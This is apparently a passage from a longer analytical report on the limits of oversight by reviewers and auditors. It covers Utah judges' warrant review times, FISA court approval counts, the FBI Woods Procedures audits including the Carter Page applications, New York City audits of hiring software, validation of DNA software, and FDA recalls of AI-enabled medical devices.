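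Anyone who claims that a catastrophe is less likely than 1 in 10,000 must therefore usually rely on more than a clean record, such as knowledge of how the system works, how its builders tested it and why its safeguards should work. An overseer normally gets this knowledge from documents, and someone still has to check whether the documents are accurate.

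## Approval rates and reading times in warrant review

Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides on it. De Figueiredo and colleagues, who know of no other state that records opening times, used these records for the largest quantitative study of US warrants so far.

Utah introduced the system in 2008, after its Supreme Court upheld a warrantless blood test in a case where the alcohol could have left the driver's blood before an officer obtained a warrant in person. The officer now picks a template with the standard wording and adds the facts, the place to search, the items to seize and a summary of their qualifications, known as the "hero statement". The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the affidavit on a screen. Reading time runs from then until the judge approves or refuses the warrant. Judges are on call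 for between a week and a month, and they handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions in the same shift.

The sample covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. The recorded time should normally be an upper limit on reading time, since it includes interruptions and any changes the judge makes to the warrant. Some judges said the software had thrown them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock and made reviews look shorter than they were. The researchers found no sign of this but conceded their data probably wouldn't show it.

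A larger gap is that state agencies delete refused and withdrawn applications within weeks or months. The researchers had times for every application but texts only for the approved ones, so they could not re-check the refusals, which would have been the easiest way to test the judges.

### How often and how fast judges approved

Judges approved just over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, or 90% and 97% if applications that officers withdrew before a decision are counted. Officers often resubmitted applications after a refusal, and they submitted one seventeen times. Because the state deletes the refused versions, outsiders can't tell whether an officer added evidence or found a more lenient judge.

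Judges refused about 6% of first submissions. Because of the selection effect, even that small share could include most of the defective ones.

Review times are more informative than approval rates. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, and the median refusal took 6 minutes and 54 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that one might expect refusals to be faster, because a judge can refuse as soon as one requirement is missing but has to read to the end to approve. They infer that judges start out expecting to approve. That is plausible, but a judge who refuses must also spend time writing a reason.

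Warrant review was already this fast before software. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found that the median proceeding lasted 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult would read in about four minutes. A judge who finished it in the median approval time, about three minutes, would have read about 345 words a minute, which is fast but not implausible for someone with legal training. The study's conclusion that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved therefore depends on how fast one thinks a judge can read. The conclusion is much harder to dispute for the fastest reviews. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts in support of a no-knock search at night. Reading all of it in that time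 would have required about 3,500 words a minute.

The researchers also tested whether judges spent longer on longer affidavits. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". The low correlation is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because the researchers kept reviews of up to 60 hours in the data. A judge who opens a file and then takes a phone call adds minutes unrelated to the affidavit's length, and a few very long interruptions could hide a real relationship. When the researchers controlled for other features of the judge and the warrant, each additional 600 words added about a minute of review time. That pace is closer to scanning for key words than to careful reading.

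### The innocent explanations

Judges, lawyers and academics who saw early results suggested several reasons why a quick review might still be proper. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested some of these reasons by removing the applications each one applied to and recalculating the median.

| Approved applications included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Drunk-driving warrants only | 1:58 |
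| All except drunk-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| All except close copies of other affidavits | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

Judges approve drunk-driving warrants faster than other warrants, but there are too few of them to explain the overall speed of review. These warrants usually authorise a blood test. They are short and formulaic, and the driver's blood alcohol falls while the officer waits.

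The test for copied affidavits is less convincing. Officers who investigate a group often file nearly identical affidavits for each suspect, and a judge who has read one can reasonably skim the rest. The researchers scored each pair of affidavits for similarity and removed any that closely matched another. But this also removed the first affidavit in each set, which the judge presumably read most carefully, so the test can't show how much time the copies saved.

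The best innocent explanation for the quick approvals is that practised judges may skip the standard wording, officer's credentials and other template material that make up about half of a typical affidavit. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which an ordinary reader could finish in two minutes, so a judge who went straight to them would have had time to read them in a typical case. Many approvals were too quick even for that, including some of those that took less than a minute.

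A high approval rate could also result from prosecutors stopping weak applications before they reach a judge. But the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, says that prosecutors or police supervisors screen only some requests and that the state doesn't require them to. A judge who relies on this screening also leaves the merits review to the side requesting the warrant.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the differences between judges. In the most extreme cases, one judge's median reading time was nine or ten times that of a colleague in the same district. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80%. Former prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve applications, which surprised the researchers. These comparisons are approximate because the available records did not show which judge had refused an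 application. De Figueiredo and colleagues inferred this from patterns in the on-call shifts and left out two districts where the patterns were unclear.

Judges also don't receive applications at random. Officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on call. If they do this mainly with weak applications, lenient judges approve the most despite getting the weakest files, so judges differ in strictness more than their approval rates suggest. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds its case for concern persuasive even without a baseline for how long a review should take. Part of that case is that most judges refuse at least 4% or 5% of applications, which casts doubt on any judge who refuses none.

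De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the system as a whole is not a pure rubber stamp. Judges refuse some applications, and they are unlikely to do so at random. The evidence better fits a system in which some judges check the applications and others mostly sign them.

### What the researchers found when they read the warrants

The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications. As they expected, they found most of them justified, but they judged the grounds for "several" to be missing or very thin. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat and asked for DNA samples from both people in the car, without explaining in the affidavit what the DNA would prove. In another, an officer had traced an illegal video to an internet account and asked to search everyone who lived at the address, relying only on experience of similar cases. More often the faults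 were minor, such as a missing address or a sentence that made little sense.

The researchers then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone for evidence of drug offences. The officer had apparently put the details in the wrong fields, and the judge issued a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner or address, so as written it covered any phone that fitted the description. The researchers think the error was probably harmless. It is still good evidence of how carefully the judge reviewed the warrant, because anyone who read the finished document should have noticed the problem.

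These readings don't give an error rate. The paper doesn't say exactly how many of the 231 warrants fell short, and the researchers chose the 40 fast ones because they expected to find problems there. They also assessed probable cause themselves, and judges disagree widely about that standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges put the certainty it requires anywhere from 10% to 90%.

The paper's proposed reforms would mostly change how judges get feedback. Courts could pick past decisions at random and have other judges review them, perhaps with prosecutors and defence lawyers present. Courts could also show judges their own review times, which judges probably overestimate. Those who spoke to the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute. The paper also suggests specialist panels for no-knock and digital searches, compulsory review by a prosecutor or police chief for the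 most serious requests, and more money for courts. It rejects a minimum review time because this would delay officers without ensuring that judges read the application. Random audits look the most useful because they would also begin to supply the missing error rate, whereas compulsory screening might only add another signature.

### The reply from Utah's courts

The Utah judiciary disputes the study in a statement that appears in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary says it raised concerns about the method and pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It adds that, according to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

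The judiciary's figure of twelve minutes and the study's figure of three minutes can both be right. The study's figure is a median, although KSL NewsRadio calls it an average. The judiciary's is presumably a mean, which a few very long reviews can raise a great deal. In the study's own data, one refused application stayed open for 126 days, which adds more than five minutes to the mean for all 33,465 applications. The mean is 22 minutes 45 seconds with every review included, and 9 minutes 3 seconds without the 17 that lasted more than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported the same pattern in an earlier set of about 9,400 Utah warrants, where the average review took about eight minutes but judges approved nearly 60% in less than three.

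The median better reflects what usually happens to an application, so the 12-minute figure does little to weaken the main finding. The complaint about inaccurate data could matter more, but the statement KSL NewsRadio quoted contained no details of the inaccuracies. De Figueiredo and colleagues say they discussed possible errors with court staff and judges many times and found no evidence of serious problems.

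### Two ways of counting at the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may carry out electronic surveillance and physical searches for foreign intelligence purposes. By one official count, its approval rate is even higher than that of Utah's judges. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government filed 254 final applications in 2025. Of these, 250 contained requests for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, modifying eight.

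The court's own count is very different. The government must normally send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises questions, the government can change or withdraw the request. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress has required since 2015, counts the applications the court granted, modified and denied. The 2025 figures, as relayed by the Department of Justice, cover 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 as proposed (61%), modified 82 (32%), denied 15 in part and denied three in full. These totals include changes made before the final filing and requests the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted.

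The contrast is clearest in the government's requests for business records. By the Department of Justice's count, the government filed three final applications in 2025 and the court approved all three without modification. The court counts all three as modified, because it granted none as first proposed. Both counts are accurate, but the Department starts counting at the final application, after most of the argument is over.

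A high rate of modification shows that the review has some effect on what the government asks for, but not how large the effect is, because the totals count a change of wording the same as the removal of a target. The government may also have made some changes for its own reasons. The court can question only what the government tells it, which is a serious limit because auditors later found factual errors in surveillance applications the court had approved.

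Utah's records have no comparable category. They class each application as approved, refused or withdrawn, so a judge who struck half the items from a warrant would appear to have approved it. Counting such changes might make Utah's judges look more careful, but probably not by much. They received about 37 applications a day in 2019, and a judge who approves one in 40 seconds has little time to edit it.

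### What a time record can prove

A time record can show that a judge did not read an affidavit, since nobody reads 2,700 words in 46 seconds. It can't confirm that a judge read one, because a judge who has the file open for 20 minutes may have spent 19 of them on another case. If judges learned that someone was checking their times, they could leave files open for longer, which would make the records much less useful.

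A warrant may be justified even if the judge didn't read the affidavit. If an officer describes a driver who smelled of alcohol and failed a roadside test, the blood test is justified however quickly the judge signs. In 2019 Utah's courts resisted a reform proposal, arguing that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Review times alone can't disprove that. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because defendants seldom challenge searches successfully. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. To find out whether the 46-second warrant was justified, someone would have to read the whole affidavit and compare it with what the police knew.

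## Audits that compare approved files with the facts

Comparing an approved application with the evidence behind it takes far more work than timing a judge's review. Auditors have to obtain the underlying records, trace each claim to its source and count what was false, unsupported or left out. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, has done this for applications that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved.

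These audits largely avoid the selection effect because they estimate how many approved applications are defective, regardless of what applicants fixed or dropped before filing. They don't give the reviewer's detection rate, which also depends on how many defective applications the reviewer stopped.

An audit's result depends heavily on which records the auditors open. If they look only at the file that supports an application, they can find that a claim has no source. If they also search the agency's other records, they may find that the claim was true, or that the applicant left out evidence against it. Even then, they may not learn whether an informant told the truth.

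### The FBI's Woods Procedures

In November 2000, the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with a set of checks called the Woods Procedures, meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2021) explains how they work.

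The agent in charge of the case builds a "Woods File" with a document supporting every factual claim in the application. If the application relies on a confidential source, the source's handling agent or another authorised official must confirm the application's statements to the court about the source's reliability. A supervisor then checks the file, and both the agent and the supervisor sign a form. The court can authorise surveillance of an American for up to 90 days at a time, and the agent must recheck the old claims for each renewal.

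These checks matter more for foreign intelligence surveillance than for an ordinary search warrant, because the target rarely gets a chance to challenge the application later. But the procedures have two large gaps. When a claim comes from a confidential source, the agent only has to document that the source made it, not that it is true. The agent also has to support only the facts in the application, so a Woods File can be complete even if the agent left out strong evidence that the target is innocent.

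### How the Carter Page applications passed

Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with the Russian government. In August 2016 FBI lawyers considered it a "close call" whether there was probable cause to put him under surveillance, and the FBI did not apply for permission. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a private research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Two days later the FBI told the Justice Department that it was ready to apply.

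The court approved the first application in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017, which allowed about 11 months of surveillance. A different judge considered each application. More senior officials than usual read the first one before it was filed.

The Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses for his examination of the case. He told a Senate committee that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last renewal (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

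Five of the first seven were mainly omissions. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that Page had told this agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The application used some of the same contacts as evidence against him. A Justice Department lawyer had asked about Page's relationship with the agency, and the case agent had replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope". The application also left out recorded statements in which Page denied meeting two Russians whom, according to Steele's reports, he had met in secret.

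An agent could leave out all of this and still have a complete Woods File. Steele's main allegations also met the standard, because the file only had to show that Steele had made them. The FBI had nothing to corroborate his specific claims about Page. In January 2017, Steele's main source told the FBI things that cast serious doubt on the reports, but agents did not pass this on to the Justice Department, and later renewal applications left it out.

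If followed carefully, the Woods Procedures might have caught the other two of the seven errors. The application described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", which overstated its record. The procedures required the handling agent's approval for this description, but nobody had obtained it, and he later told investigators that he would have refused. The application also asserted that Steele had not given information directly to the press for a particular news article. The FBI based this on the premise that he had shared his research only with the FBI and his client, but a document in the Woods File showed that he had also given it to the State Department.

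The Justice Department eventually concluded that at least two of the four applications had lacked probable cause. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance, or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone. But he also did not receive a satisfactory explanation for the errors.

### The audit of 29 other applications

To find out whether the Page case was an exception, Horowitz's auditors visited eight FBI field offices in early 2020 and picked 29 approved applications for surveillance of Americans. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained claims that their files contradicted or did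 not clearly support, with an average of about 20 problems each.

The auditors had looked only in the Woods Files. FBI lawyers then searched the FBI's other records, and the Justice Department reported the remaining errors to the court. The final figures, from DOJ OIG, vary widely depending on what counts as a defect.

| What counts as a defect | Number in the 29 applications |
|---|---|
| A claim that was wrong, incomplete or poorly supported in the Woods File | 418 |
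| A claim that was still wrong, incomplete or unsupported after a search of other FBI records | 209 |
| An error that the Justice Department judged material, meaning that it could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause | 4 |
| An error that the Justice Department thought had undermined probable cause | 0 |

Half of the 418 problems were therefore only paperwork failures, in which the FBI had the right document but had not put it in the file. Most of the real errors were small too. Of the 205 that the Justice Department considered immaterial, 80 were typing mistakes or wrong dates. Some of the others sound less trivial. One application said that the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the file named a country on another continent.

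The Justice Department reported errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The FBI emphasised how rare the errors were. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual claims, and the FBI put the number with errors at 64, or 2.4%. With nearly 200 claims per application, even a low error rate can leave mistakes in most applications.

In one of the four material errors, an application said that the target supported a particular group, but the evidence showed only support for a cause. emptywheel's *DOJ’s Accounting of Its FISA Errors Cannot Be Compared* (2020), a commentary on a national security blog, explains that a terrorist organisation counts as a foreign power under the surveillance law but a radical cause does not. The mistake could therefore have turned a protected opinion into grounds for surveillance. The Justice Department replied that it had enough other evidence against the target.

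The Justice Department had submitted these applications itself, and the Inspector General did not judge for himself which errors were material. There are reasons to be cautious about the Department's count. Internal reviewers had previously examined 42 applications, nearly all outside the sample, and found about 390 problems without classing any as material. FBI lawyers had found most of these problems but had not sent their results to the Justice Department lawyers who decided what was material. In the audit of 29 applications, FBI field staff dismissed 30 problems that Department lawyers later classed as errors. The lawyers judged one of these a material omission, although the field office had called it "subjective".

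The earlier internal reviews were also easier to pass because field offices learned in advance which applications the reviewers would examine, and agents had time to find missing documents. Reviews with advance notice could reasonably test whether the claims were true, but not whether agents had checked them before going to court. In 2020 the Justice Department said it would stop giving notice for its routine accuracy reviews and would record which documents were missing when the reviewers arrived.

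Supervisors were supposed to catch these problems before the applications reached the court. They had to certify that they had checked every claim against the Woods File, but their signature was usually the only record of the check, so the auditors couldn't tell how thorough any single review had been. Given the number of problems, many supervisors probably had not looked closely.

### What the Woods audits missed

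The audit of 29 applications can't show how many had omissions like those in the Page case, because the auditors did not search for missing facts. Even so, two of the four material errors were omissions. In one, an agent reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke law enforcement officers. Omissions did the most damage in the Page case, so without a systematic search for them, the zero in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks.

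The number of errors in a Woods File also seems to be a poor guide to whether surveillance was justified. As emptywheel points out, the Page applications appeared to have fewer Woods File errors than the average application in the wider audit, yet at least two of them lacked probable cause. This is only one case, and the Inspector General categorised errors differently in the two reviews. But if the pattern is common, an overseer who ranked applications by paperwork quality would often investigate the wrong ones.

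Some FBI staff thought the audit encouraged the wrong priorities. One field office complained about having to create "picture perfect Woods binders" that supported every detail, whether or not it mattered to probable cause. The complaint has some merit, since an agent who spends a day correcting dates has less time to look for evidence that the target is innocent. DOJ OIG replied that the FBI should treat every error as potentially serious, because even small mistakes reveal weaknesses in the process. That is a good reason to investigate small errors, but doing so doesn't replace searching for omissions.

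The Justice Department began such searches, which it calls completeness reviews, in May 2020. Its lawyers examine a sample of applications for material facts that the FBI left out. Officials said these reviews took a lot of time but were already useful. Completeness reviews are closer to merits review than the Woods Procedures are, because the lawyers have to decide which missing facts matter.

The audit is also a weak basis for estimating error rates across the FBI. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, and DOJ OIG warns against projecting the results to other applications. For example, four of the 29 applications, or 14%, had no original Woods File. When the FBI checked more than 7,000 applications, the auditors could identify only 183 with missing or incomplete files, or less than 3%. The small sample may have included an unusually high share of missing files,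 but field offices supplied the figures for the larger count, and the auditors consider 183 a minimum.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Two groups of officials in New York City reviewed the same companies and reached very different results. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

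The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement in December 2025. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential instances.

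If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city's detection rate was about 6%. That estimate is rough, because nobody has established that all the potential violations were real, and one company may account for several. But even if only eight were real, the city would have found one in eight. The Comptroller partly blamed the way staff had done the reviews, without using the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

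The city also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

Both reviews tested whether companies had complied with Local Law 144, not whether their software was fair or good at choosing workers. The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer with a very low ratio could therefore comply, although it might still break other discrimination laws.

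A good ratio can also be uninformative. Software that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group but be useless for finding good employees. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender, so software that rejected every older applicant could pass. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, which makes the ratios harder to calculate reliably.

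Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They add that even some of the auditors who do this work have argued that the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the missing audits don't prove that the other companies broke it. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes a researcher who said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over this decision. An employer can say that its software only advises a human recruiter and publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that is ignoring the law.

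The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. This could help address missing audits, since an official who sees how a recruiter uses the software can judge whether the law covers it. It would do less to improve the audits themselves unless the city also changed what they must measure.

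### Forensic software and a standard with few firm demands

A study of DNA software found a similar weakness in a technical standard. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse samples that may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not.

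Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to validate it by testing it on samples from known contributors. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these validation studies as audits and compares five of them with ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board. All five tested STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida.

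Jin and colleagues concluded that all five studies could count as compliant. They then worked out what the standard's drafters seemed to want from a validation study and found that all five fell short of this at every stage, from choosing what to test to reporting the results.

Some laboratories tested the software but not how people use it. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number. ASB 018 requires laboratories to evaluate such inputs and to "address" accuracy, but it doesn't require them to measure how a wrong input affects accuracy. Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst would not know in a real case. In one of the New York studies, analysts made their own estimates and guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Several of the underestimated samples produced false negatives, in which the software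 wrongly pointed away from a real contributor.

The laboratories also tended not to say in advance what results would be unacceptable, and ASB 018 doesn't require it. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Those rates may be acceptable for some uses, but without a limit set beforehand, it is hard to know what would have counted as a failure.

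ASB 018 requires "sufficient" testing but doesn't define the word. To test whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's later study used eight samples with two to five contributors. It is also unclear who did some of the testing. The Colorado report includes a memo suggesting that STRmix's developer had prepared the summary and data, and ASB 018 does not clearly forbid this.

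The most serious gap is that none of the five studies used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample, although a validation study is supposed to establish which kinds the software can analyse reliably. According to New York's later report, a "trained analyst" would recognise and correct some faulty results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this. Judges sometimes rely on the limits that validation studies set. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, for example, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated.

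The study has important limits. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of ASB 018, so a strict inspector might have failed some of the laboratories. They had only five public reports, although STRmix's developers say that 91 US laboratories use the program. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this type of software. This gives them relevant experience but could also affect their view of the software. The researchers relied on the laboratories' reports and did not test the software, so they can't say how often it gives a wrong answer in a criminal case.

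The studies provide stronger evidence about the standard. Three of the five were finished before ASB 018 existed, and only Maryland's claimed to follow it. If laboratories could meet the standard without knowing about it, it probably required little that they weren't already doing. Courts may still give weight to compliance. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a program of this type complied with the relevant standards, including those from ASB, and counted this in favour of letting the jury see its results.

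## Device recalls and search results after approval

Auditors who re-check a file can find out whether its claims were true, but not whether the approved device later harmed patients or the approved search found what the police were looking for. Researchers have used recalls to study harm from devices, and hit rates to study whether searches succeeded. Both are forms of outcome review, and both cover only approved cases.

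### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The most recent recall studies cover devices that use AI, such as software that marks possible tumours on a scan or a scanner with such software built in. Nearly all of these devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require tests on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share in an older study of all 510(k) devices.

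The 43% figure probably overstates how early recalls happen, because one faulty product can account for many recall events and devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 have not had time for a late recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated the risk per device, adjusting for short follow-up. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and another 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly risk still falls by about half after the first year.

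The researchers then sorted the devices by whether their makers had reported no clinical validation, a retrospective study using existing patient data, or a prospective trial on new patients. Recalled devices without validation averaged 3.4 recall events, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective study and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for ownership, clearance period and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

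Ownership was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events and almost 99% of recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Validation was missing for 78% of recalled devices from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones, compared with 40% for private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing public companies to launch too soon. However, private companies had only about 15 of the 182 events, so their 40% is only a rough estimate.

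*PROACTIVE-AI* used the same dataset to train a model that predicts recalls, and found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the most useful predictor. This finding adds little independent support because the model was trained on the same recalls.

### A second study with wider intervals

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall by August 2024. Both teams started from the FDA's public list of AI devices, so their samples largely overlap. Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that recalls occur at twice the rate in one group as in the other.

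| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio (95% credible interval) | Devices with the feature | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware combined with software | 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) | 239 | 29 |
| European safety notice but no US adverse event report | 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10) | 25 | 7 |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71) | 31 | 12 |
| Problem report with too little information | 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87) | 18 | 9 |
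| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) | 180 | 13 |

The last three intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still count these as increased risks because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. That threshold is reasonable for choosing what to investigate further, but it is a weak basis for a rule. The estimate for incorrect use is based on 12 recalled devices, and the interval for missing clinical information ranges from a slightly lower risk to 3.5 times the risk.

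The difference is much larger in the raw data, where 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study had a recall, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose summary didn't say. The ratio falls from nearly three to 1.39 partly because the model pulls uncertain estimates towards 1, to guard against chance findings among more than 30 candidate factors. Hardware is probably another reason. Devices that combine hardware and software made up 26% of the sample but 67% of the recalls, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

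A scanner can fail in ways that have nothing to do with its AI. One maker recalled a scanner because lubricating grease could leave spots on images of the head, and another because the noise could damage patients' hearing. A clinical study of the algorithm would have caught neither problem. But makers blamed software design for 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary software testing might catch some of these software faults, such as showing a doctor another patient's scan, sooner than a clinical trial would.

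*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the device data that Ren and colleagues used. It also records the design of each clinical study.

| Clinical study in the FDA's public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 3 (7.3%) |
| Randomised | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
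| Study reported, design not stated | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| No study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices with the strongest study designs were recalled about as often as devices with no study. The counts are tiny, and the most likely explanation is that makers run prospective trials mainly for riskier products. But because makers chose which devices to test, the same kind of confounding could affect every comparison in these studies. The recall rates can't show what would have happened to an untested device if its maker had tested it.

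### What the public summaries leave out

Devices with "no reported validation" may still have been validated, because that label is based on the FDA's published summaries, which often omit study details. For the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 47% of summaries gave no study design, 53% gave no sample size and 96% did not describe the patients' demographic characteristics. Six summaries cited a randomised trial, and three reported results for patients, such as survival. Only 28% described a safety assessment; the share was 37% for devices cleared before 2021 and 13% for later ones.

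An FDA reviewer may have seen evidence that the public summary omits. The recall studies therefore test whether a sparse summary predicts a later recall, and they provide little information about the evidence the reviewer weighed. A sparse summary could still be a useful warning sign for a hospital deciding what to buy, even if the missing study did not cause the recall.

### What a recall measures

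Since makers start most recalls themselves, a careful company that investigates every complaint could have more recalls than a careless one with worse products.

A device's chance of being recalled depends as much on how often it is used as on its maker's care. Suppose that two devices have the same fault, which gives a wrong result in one scan in 10,000, and that users notice and report one wrong result in five. Hospitals use the first device for 100,000 scans a year and the second for 1,000. The first maker has an 86% chance of receiving at least one report that year, and the second has a 2% chance. Only the first device is therefore likely to have a recall, even though both are equally faulty.

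Lee and colleagues did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. Public companies may account for such a large share of recalled units simply because they sell more, so the ownership result may be weak evidence about safety. Wider use could also explain part of the validation result. Recalls of devices without validation involved an average of about 12,200 units, compared with 6,500 for validated devices, which suggests that the unvalidated devices were more common in hospitals.

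Adverse event reports don't fill the gap. By November 2024 the FDA's database held 489 reports for the same 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death, but they concerned only 36 devices. It is hard to believe that the other 655 never produced a harmful error. In the data of Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither a US adverse event report nor a European safety notice, so anyone watching only those two databases would have had no warning before those devices were recalled. Some makers may have found the fault themselves, and the researchers may have missed reports that used a different product name.

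Errors by diagnostic software are especially easy to miss. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, nothing has visibly malfunctioned. The patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may think to blame the software. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of safety evidence on medical AI, concludes that incident reports show AI devices contributing to real harm but can't provide reliable rates. It cites an analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm.

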